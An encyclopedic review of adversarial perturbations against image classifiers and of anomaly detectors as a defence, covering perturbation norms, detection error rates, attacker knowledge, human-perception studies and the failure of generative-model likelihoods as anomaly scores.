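# Anomaly detection as a defence against adversarial perturbations, and how small perturbations evade it

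## What an adversarial perturbation is and what a detector does

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is usually small, such as a slight shift in the colours of a photograph or a few extra keywords in a document. One defence leaves the model unchanged and adds a detector, which either accepts each input or flags it as altered. This approach comes from anomaly detection, an older practice in statistics and computer security. Analysts describe normal data and look for anything that departs from it, such as a card payment unlike the customer's others. How well this works against adversarial perturbations depends on how much trace a small perturbation leaves and on what the attacker knows about the detector.

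### Perturbations, budgets and norms

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. An image input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, converts the logits into probabilities, and returns the class with the highest probability. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ to produce an adversarial example, $x' = x + \delta$, intended to make the classifier return a wrong label. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

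*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) described an attack that used the slope of a classifier's score to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely perceptible changes to photographs can make deep networks mislabel them, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

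The perturbation $\delta$ must be limited, because an attacker with no limit could turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct label. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make, by a stated measure of distance. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual condition, $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, and also requires that a human would still give the altered input $x'$ its original label.

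The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one value. If an attacker alters three values by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the change has an L2 size of 0.5 and an L-infinity size of 0.4. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image slightly, while an L2 budget also allows a large change to a few values.

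Other applications need other distances. The PDF experiments limited the number of keywords an attacker could add, because inserting content is easy but deleting it tends to corrupt the file. The definitions do not guarantee that a change with a small norm will go unnoticed.

### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the best-known explanation of why such small changes can cause misclassification. The explanation requires only a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score.

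Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 values, and suppose that every weight has magnitude 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker changes each value by 8/255, about 3% of its range. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the products are positive and the score rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 47.$$

If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only

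$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.12.$$

Both perturbations have exactly the same size, whichever norm one uses (8/255 in L-infinity, about 12.2 in L2). They differ only in direction, and direction is worth a factor of almost 400 here. For a sense of scale, suppose the pixel values sit around 0.5 and the signs of the weights bear no relation to the picture. The score of the unaltered image is then typically about 2 in either direction, and an attacker could reverse it by moving a third of the values by a single grey level out of 255. (The weights of a trained classifier do line up with its data, so real scores run larger, but there is a lot of room between 2 and 47.)

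In general, the matched change shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The effect therefore grows in proportion to $n$, while the L-infinity size stays at $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on logistic regression, a linear model for which the calculation is exact. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and matched changes of 0.25 per pixel raised that to 99%. A quarter of the full range is a large change, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after it.

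The same gap between matched and random changes shows up in networks with hidden layers. For two small networks that read handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations, with an average size per pixel of about 0.06, that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 on the same images caused no errors. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. A classifier's accuracy on noisy images is therefore very weak evidence of how well it resists an attacker.

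An attacker only needs the signs of the weights to perturb the input to a linear classifier. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. The attacker shifts every value slightly in the harmful direction, brings the result back within the budget if necessary, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Deep networks are not linear, so the sum above does not describe them, and linearity is one explanation among several. Some evidence supports it. Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations in a single step, as if the network were linear, and a maxout network (whose units are piecewise linear) still misread 89.4% of the resulting digits. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related result for convolutional networks, a standard design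 for images. If the weights are random, then with high probability one gradient step with an L2 length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ flips the decision, where $d$ is the number of input values. That is essentially the shortest distance possible. The proof covers only untrained networks, so it does not show how training changes the result.

Rival accounts attribute adversarial examples to the data or to how a network stores what it has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label but make no sense to people and can be destroyed by a slight change. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts this explanation for some adversarial examples and treats others as bugs, which are blind spots of one set of weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial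 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that the main cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so an attacker can activate many of them slightly and the overlaps add up on a chosen target. As a control, Stevinson and colleagues gave a toy network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they hold that no single explanation covers every case. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links two of the accounts by arguing that a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features and then has fewer features to represent, but it also describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

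The disagreement matters for detection because a perturbation should leave a trace somewhere inside the network if it activates features in combinations that natural data never produce, as Stevinson and colleagues think it often does. There may be much less to find if it instead adds patterns that are ordinary, predictive parts of the data.

### The defended system and its error rates

A defended system uses a detector to check each input before passing on the classifier's label. The detector computes an anomaly score, a single number that is meant to be high for altered inputs and low for ordinary ones. The system compares this score with a threshold that the operator chooses. If the score is below the threshold, the system accepts the input and passes on the label. If the score is above it, the system rejects the input or sends it to a person for review. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses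 in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a version that does not label inputs it flags as adversarial. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

That choice trades missed attacks against false alarms. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A true positive rate is close to meaningless on its own, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt two detectors that learn from examples of attacked images. On handwritten digits, both caught about 98% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of the ordinary photographs. The designers of the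 two detectors had made no claims about CIFAR-10.

Researchers show the whole trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly picked attacked input scores higher than a randomly picked ordinary one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

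The area under the ROC curve can make a detector look better than it is, because it counts thresholds that no operator would use. A detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 10%, and everything from there on, has an area of 0.9, but it is useless to anyone who can accept false alarms on only 1% of inputs. The alternative is to fix a tolerable false positive rate and report how many attacks get through. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues held false alarms at 0.5% and counted the malicious files that their classifiers missed. At that setting, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine almost every time.

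### What the attacker needs and what the attacker knows

An attacker facing a classifier without a detector only has to cause a wrong decision. If there is a detector, the same altered input must also avoid raising an alarm, while staying within the perturbation budget.

The two requirements can conflict, but having to look normal does not always make evasion harder. Biggio and colleagues had already tried something like the combination, without a separate detector. They added a "mimicry" term to the attacker's objective, which drew each altered file towards regions where legitimate files are common. This made evasion harder against the linear classifier, because it used up changes that would have been more effective at fooling the classifier. It made evasion much easier against the neural networks, because their score was so flat in places that the attacker had no slope to follow without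 the mimicry term.

How easily an attacker can meet the second requirement depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels, and the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses the same three:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that there is a detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place but has neither its parameters nor the exact data its builders trained it on.
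- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector fully, parameters included.

The three levels describe how much the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner generally let the attacker have access to the classifier at all three levels, because they want to measure what the detector adds to security.

An attacker with limited knowledge of a system can still attack it by training a substitute on similar data and crafting adversarial examples against that, since these often work on the real system too. In the PDF experiments, an attacker using a substitute trained on 100 files, a fifth of the original training set, evaded the real classifier only slightly less often than an attacker with full knowledge.

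A detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it is unlikely to stop an attacker who knows about it. But catching those attacks shows only that the standard attacks of the time leave recognisable traces. A harder test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs against the classifier and detector together. All ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied failed this test to some degree.

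### Rejecting an altered input and classifying it correctly

A system can withstand an attack either by labelling the perturbed input correctly or by rejecting it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines robustness for each case. Without a detector, a classifier is robust on an input $x$ if it gives the correct label to $x$ and to every point within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The share of inputs for which this holds is its robust accuracy. The paper models a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". This system is robust on $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. It must not reject the unaltered $x$, because otherwise a system that rejected every input would score perfectly.

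Under this definition, a missed alarm is harmless if the classifier still labels the altered input correctly. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner rebuilt flagged 98.5% of attacked digits when the attacker was unaware of the detector. It labelled about half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so the attack succeeded on about 0.75% of digits.

The value of rejecting an input depends on what the system can do instead. A bank that reads cheques by machine can pass a doubtful one to a clerk and lose a few minutes, but a car that rejects its camera's view of a road sign must still respond to the sign. Researchers turned to detection largely because classifying perturbed inputs correctly had proved difficult and rejecting them looked easier. Tramèr later challenged that assumption with a proof.

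## Why perturbations are expected to be too small to notice

Most research on adversarial perturbations takes for granted that the attacker will keep the change small. The reasoning is short:

1. An alarm costs the attacker.
2. People and detectors notice large changes.
3. So an attacker who wants to succeed keeps the changes small.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give a typical reason for thinking that raising an alarm hurts the attacker. An airport guard who recognises that a traveller is in disguise can detain them, and it then hardly matters that the disguise fooled the face-recognition system.

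The assumption that perturbations will be too small to notice fits some attackers well. It is unreliable as a general rule, because a change that is small by one measure can be obvious by another, and because many attackers have no observer to hide from.

### Small, unnoticed and unflagged

"Too small to notice" can mean that a perturbation has a small norm, that people do not notice it, or that a detector does not flag it. Any of these can hold without the others.

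Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people will barely see the difference if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images the change is large in every norm. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels that is black on the left and white on the right, the shift turns a column of 32 pixels from one extreme to the other, so its L-infinity size is 1, the largest possible, and its L2 size is √96, or about 9.8. An attacker who moved every value in the image by 8/255 would reach an L2 size of only 1.7. Sharif and colleagues give an L-infinity size of at least 0.87 and an L2 size of at least 15.8 for slight shifts or rotations that caused a network to misread two real photographs (a dog as a cat, a horse as a truck).

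A machine may easily detect a change that people cannot see. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the middle layers of an image classifier and trained it to tell attacked images from clean ones. Some of their attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs moved each colour value by no more than 1 to 4 levels out of 255, and they report that people could see no difference at any setting they showed. When attackers did not know about the detector, it was right more than 80% of the time on every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time on those that pushed it below 10%. Half the test images were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

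A sticker on a stop sign, by contrast, is plainly visible and changes some pixels by nearly the maximum amount. Drivers still think little of it because road signs often have stickers, and a detector that flags departures from ordinary street scenes may miss it for the same reason. "People do not notice it" can therefore mean either that they cannot tell something has changed or that they see nothing unusual. Drivers never see the sign without its sticker, so they have no original for comparison, and the attacker only needs the sign to look like something one might find on a street.

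### How well norms track human perception

Researchers originally chose the L-infinity norm to reflect the limits of digital sensors, not of eyesight. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Goodfellow and colleagues used it because these sensors round their readings and so miss any change below a certain size. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that attack designers still typically choose a norm without systematically studying how it affects the perturbation's appearance.

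The one-pixel shift shows that a small norm is not necessary for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues set out to show that it is not sufficient either. They recruited 399 people online, and each labelled 25 small images from one of three sets. The first set was unaltered. The team altered the second to fool a neural network while trying to keep the images looking the same. The third had changes of about the same size, chosen to mislead people as well. The study covered the L2 and L-infinity norms and L0, which counts the pixels that differ. The percentages are the share of correct answers.

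| Size of the change | Images | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4 to 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels, and people then confidently read them as other digits. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) similarly argues that removing a few important edges from a photograph can change what people see, even though the change has a small norm.

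The budgets in this study were large, though. An L-infinity size of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit of 6 because they found no established one. They concede that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people, and they do not claim that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible. They show that the budget alone does not keep an image looking the same. Defenders who train a network to give the original label to everything within such a budget may therefore be teaching it to give labels that nearly every human viewer would reject.

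Attempts to find a better measure have had mixed results. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on changes that people can only just notice. None of the measures tested matched human judgement, including pixel norms, SSIM (a standard index of image quality), and distances between a network's internal representations of the two images. The 3-norm, which cubes the changes where L2 squares them, came closest but still left a lot of variation unexplained. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports better results for LPIPS, a learned distance that compares how a trained network responds to two images. Across seven kinds of attack, LPIPS correlated well with how easily people could see the alterations. These findings can both be right, since a measure may rank attacks correctly without locating the point at which people begin to notice them.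 But Gilmer and colleagues had already objected that a learned distance relies on a neural network of the kind that attackers fool.

An attacker can also make a change that looks natural without limiting its norm. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that recolour objects or alter their texture. In a user study, 598 online workers saw pairs of images, one original and one altered, for three seconds each and chose the one they thought was realistic. They picked the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. At least ten workers judged each of 600 pairs per attack, so the shortfall is probably real, but it would matter little to an attacker.

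### Experiments on how people respond to perturbed images

People may fail to notice a perturbation and still respond to it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested this by showing each of 38 participants images for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, each followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons to say, for example, whether the image had shown a cat or a dog. The perturbations were designed to fool ten networks at once, with an added layer that blurred the images roughly as the human retina does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is enough to notice on a screen, but a person with time to look would still recognise a cat as a cat.

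Any smudge on a briefly shown picture will cause some mistakes, so the experiment needed controls. One control added each perturbation upside down, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas aligned ones succeeded 57 to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the aligned version. Of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on images with aligned perturbations than on clean images, and 22 did worse on them than on images with flipped perturbations. In another control, the picture showed neither option (an aeroplane, say, when the buttons were "cat" and "dog"), and participants chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance. This is better evidence, because a perturbation that merely spoiled the picture would not push people towards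 a particular wrong answer. Typical images from the experiment did not fool people who had unlimited time.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In a brief-viewing test of the same design, also with 38 people, error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) for aligned perturbations than for flipped ones. They also saw two weaknesses in that design. Attackers normally use perturbations smaller than 32 levels, and changes that large might cover up the parts of the picture that matter.

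They therefore ran three more experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people, no time limit, and maximum changes of 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for instance, a cat, even when the picture showed something else. They chose the version that the networks rated as more cat-like more often than chance, by 0.03 to 0.05 in one experiment and 0.05 to 0.07 in the other two, and this effect grew with the size of the perturbation.

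So these perturbations are not pure noise to people, which is interesting for theories of vision but much less useful for security. The experimenters found the bias in people's choices by making hundreds of people choose between two versions of the same picture. A guard or content moderator sees only one version and has no reason to suspect anything.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, and proposed that people might help defend against attacks. Many of its images were conspicuous, such as patches of television static and collages of object parts. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the finding. It found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

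### The trade-off between strength and detectability

A detector should limit even an attacker who evades it, because the attacker has to weaken the attack to look normal. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues measured this tradeoff in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) for poisoning, in which the attacker adds false points to a model's training data. Their results apply only by analogy to perturbations, which change the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

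An attacker who cares about nothing but damage picks the false point $x_c$ that maximises $W(x_c)$, the harm to the trained model. Frederickson and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

$$\max_{x_c}\; W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c).$$

Here $\Lambda$ measures how much the point stands out, and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares about that. In the experiments, $\Lambda$ was zero if the false point lay within a chosen distance of the nearest genuine point, and infinite beyond it. The attacker therefore controlled the strength of the attack by setting that distance.

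The team mixed two false points with 40 genuine ones from each of three datasets (spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress). Without the penalty, three of the four outlier detectors gave the false points the highest anomaly scores every time. When the distance was limited to 1, the false points mostly no longer had the highest scores.

In a test on artificial data, evading the detector made the attack much weaker. Without a detector, a single false point among 50 genuine ones reduced a linear model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded any point whose distance from its nearest neighbour exceeded a threshold, and the attacker kept the false point just within it, accuracy fell only to about 94%. The detector therefore prevented about three quarters of the damage even though it caught nothing. Thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 gave similar accuracies of 94.1%,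 94.2% and 93.9%. However, a strict threshold also discards genuine data when the world changes and new cases stop resembling old ones.

Frederickson and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect, since anomaly scores generally rose as they let the attacker move further from the genuine data. This result is partly built into their setup, because they used distance from the genuine data as their measure of strength, and several of their detectors measure roughly the same thing.

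Metzen and colleagues found a similar pattern for perturbed inputs. Larger budgets generally lowered the classifier's accuracy and made the attack easier to detect. Detectors trained on an attack with a small budget also worked reasonably well against larger budgets, but those trained on large perturbations tended to miss small ones. In one test on larger photographs, a detector did no better than chance against the smallest L2 setting of an attack. A detector trained on a larger setting of that attack was right 78% of the time on the same small perturbations, so they were detectable even though the first detector had not learned to detect them.

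However, the trade-off between damage and detectability depends on the attack method. An attack that takes a single step along the gradient was easier to detect, relative to the damage it did, than one that searches for the nearest decision boundary. As with the linear classifier, a perturbation of the same size does more harm in a better-chosen direction.

Frederickson and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off is harsher for the attacker when the model is more robust, because the attacker needs a more conspicuous change to do the same harm. They support this mainly by comparing published results. Attacks on a linear classifier of handwritten digits produced visibly odd digits, while deep networks can be fooled by changes that are very hard to detect. If the conjecture is right, making a classifier more robust also makes attacks on it easier to detect, which is a reason to work on both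 robustness and detection.

### Attackers with nobody to hide from

The objections so far concern what counts as small. Gilmer and colleagues question whether the attacker needs to keep the perturbation small at all. They sort attackers by which inputs the attacker is free to submit, and look for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that they found compelling |
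| A given input, altered in any way that preserves its content | Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks real to an observer | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching the entrance |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

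Only the top row matches the usual assumption. The people watching the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there may be no original from which to measure a perturbation's norm. The harm an alarm does to the attacker varies just as much. It is serious if a website bans an account at the first forbidden upload, and minimal if a spammer can reword the message and send it again.

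Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps an attacker, since a subtle attack may work for longer and is easier to deny. But attackers do not need subtlety, and one who cannot make a subtle change will try a more obvious one or start from a different input. The papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed often motivate the problem with a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars. An attacker can get the same result by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

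The attacker may not need a perturbation either. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Metzen and colleagues attacked was 91.3% accurate on clean images, so it misclassified nearly 9 in every 100. A detector of altered inputs can't stop this attack because the inputs are unaltered. Many of the defences in the survey made the attack more likely to succeed by increasing the error rate on ordinary images.

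### Patterns that are visible but ordinary

A recent example comes from research on stereo vision, in which a vehicle or robot judges distance with two cameras set side by side. The system finds the same point in both images and uses the difference in position to calculate how far away it is. Regular patterns such as stripes can cause errors, because one stripe looks much like the next and the system may match the wrong pair. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two universities in Japan, used such patterns to make obstacles appear closer or farther away than they were. The team found the weakness in both conventional algorithms and AI models.

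In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern can cause this kind of error if it is well placed. The university's announcement gives no success rates, and the team will present the paper in November 2026.

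These patterns are easy to see. A checkerboard projected onto a car might puzzle a passer-by, but a striped fence probably wouldn't, because such fences are common. Rampazzi stresses that the errors can also happen naturally, without an attacker. Even if an observer did become suspicious, the vehicle would probably have braked already.

Ordinary patterns are also a poor target for anomaly detection. If normal data include striped fences, a detector should accept them, and one tuned to reject them would raise a false alarm at every striped fence. The Florida team worked on the depth calculation instead. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises when a pattern repeats and stops the system from choosing a wrong depth. They modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle.

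### A small norm as a minimum test

There is a good reply to much of this. Gilmer and colleagues themselves state the principle behind it: "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one." Someone who may submit any image at all may also submit one with a tiny perturbation. A model that fails against tiny perturbations therefore fails against the freer attacker too, whether or not anyone would bother to be so discreet. (The attacker does need fine enough control over the input, and a person with a roll of stickers cannot set individual pixels.)

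Small norms are also practical for testing. To score a model on altered images, a researcher has to know the correct label for each one, and can safely assume that a very slight change doesn't affect it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview by Ian Goodfellow, treats norms as a convenient way to carry a known label over to nearby inputs, and shows that some norms do this better than others. In one example, a handwritten 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2, closer than a digit can be to a noisy copy of itself, but 0.996 apart in L-infinity, which is almost the maximum.

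Goodfellow also co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, but he dissents from part of it. He argues that the overall frequency of errors is a poor guide to security, because it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, whether it works repeatedly, and whether other models share it. Small perturbations tend to be easy to find, repeatable, and shared across models. The paper describes the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem that Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced in 2014, hoping that its solution would carry over to more realistic problems.

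Robustness to small perturbations has so far not carried over well to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background, leaving the digits legible. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

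A defence that passes the minimum test may also not be worth using. The paper reproduces a comparison between an undefended model and one hardened against small perturbations, which made it less accurate on ordinary inputs. The hardened model is the better choice only if attackers of that kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. A detector needs a similar calculation, because it raises false alarms on ordinary inputs whether or not anyone is attacking.

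## What it means for an input to be anomalous

A detector never sees the original of an altered input, so it cannot measure the alteration. It measures how unusual the input is and treats that as a sign of tampering. "Unusual" can mean at least four things:

- The input is improbable, so the process that generates normal data would rarely produce anything like it.
- The input is far from every known example, by some measure of distance.
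- The input produces unusual activations, which are the values a network computes at its inner layers.
- The input looks ordinary by itself but belongs to an unusual set. One coin landing heads is unremarkable, but fifty in a row are not.

An anomalous input is not necessarily one that the model gets wrong. In a test set attack, the misclassified photograph is unaltered, normal data, so an anomaly detector has nothing to find. A detector might flag it anyway, perhaps because it is blurred, but it would also raise a false alarm on the same photograph from an honest user. Unusual inputs can also be harmless, like the noisy digits that Szegedy and colleagues' network still classified correctly.

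### Small steps and improbable steps

Suppose normal data consist of two independent measurements, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 1 for the first measurement and 0.01 for the second. An attacker takes the point where both measurements are zero and moves it by 0.1.

The perturbation has an L2 size of 0.1 whichever measurement the attacker changes. In the first measurement, that is a tenth of a standard deviation, and 92% of normal points lie further than that from the mean. In the second, it is 10 standard deviations, and fewer than 1 in 10²² normal points lie that far from the mean.

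A tiny change can make an input clearly anomalous. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so faint pixel-by-pixel noise changes the image in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. This may partly explain why Metzen and colleagues' detector caught perturbations that people could not see.

The attacker can also choose directions in which the data vary naturally. No detector can flag a step of 0.1 in the first measurement without also rejecting most normal data. The step only helps the attacker if it changes the classifier's answer, which it may do if the classifier relies on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

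Being far from known examples is also different from having a low probability density (the concentration of probability around a point). Given 1,000 examples from this distribution, the point that moved by 0.1 in the second measurement typically lies about 0.08 from its nearest neighbour. A normal point three standard deviations out in the first measurement is typically about as far from its nearest neighbour, because examples are sparse there. A detector that uses plain distance therefore gives the two points similar scores, even though the density is more than 10¹⁹ times higher at the normal point. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance avoid this mistake by measuring distance in standard deviations.

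### Likelihoods from generative models

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so a detector that looks for improbable images has to estimate it. A generative model learns an approximation from examples, and several kinds of generative model can compute the likelihood of a new image, meaning its density under the model. The obvious detector rejects images with a low likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that likelihood can fail badly as a test for anomalies. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values,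 so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, which means Glow typically gave a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than it gave a new CIFAR-10 photograph.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and averaging five copies of Glow did not fix this. Two other types of generative model had the same problem. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

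Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10's but vary less. The mathematical argument is approximate and covers a restricted version of Glow, but it implies that turning images greyer, which reduces their variance, should raise their likelihood. They tested this and found that the likelihood rose.

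The most likely point of a Gaussian distribution can also be an anomaly. Suppose 3,072 independent Gaussian values each have a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every value equals its average, but so many values are almost never all near their averages at once. Practically every sample lies about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the centre. A sample exactly at the centre would therefore be extremely suspicious, even though its likelihood would be higher than that of any typical sample.

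*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), by the same group, therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of normal data, rather than whether it is high. This test detected the foreign images in several of the hard cases. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images systematically get higher likelihoods, and that correcting for complexity made the same models competitive detectors.

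There is still no agreed explanation. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) lists several, including errors in the models' estimates. Another, by Le Lan and Dinh, is that even a perfect model can mislead, because densities depend on how the data are represented. For example, measuring a length on a logarithmic scale changes which lengths have the highest density. More training does not seem to solve the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained generative models detect foreign inputs at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better.

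The problem may also be largely confined to images. Kim and colleagues tested the simple likelihood rule on 47 tabular datasets, where its average area under the ROC curve was 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. For Glow on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, they cite an area of 0.064, far worse than guessing. They attribute the difference to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between their values. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average score on these same datasets, so all 14 averages are probably somewhat inflated.

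A likelihood threshold therefore works reasonably well for finding anomalous rows in a table but poorly for finding anomalous photographs. These experiments used naturally occurring anomalies, so they didn't test inputs that an attacker had chosen to evade the detector.

### Ordinary activations from unusual inputs

Many detectors examine a network's activations instead of the raw input, because similar activations indicate similar content more reliably than similar pixels do. But a network learns only the features that are useful for its task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far the dogs' activations lay from those of the training images had an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The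 dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats', because the training task did not require telling the two apart.

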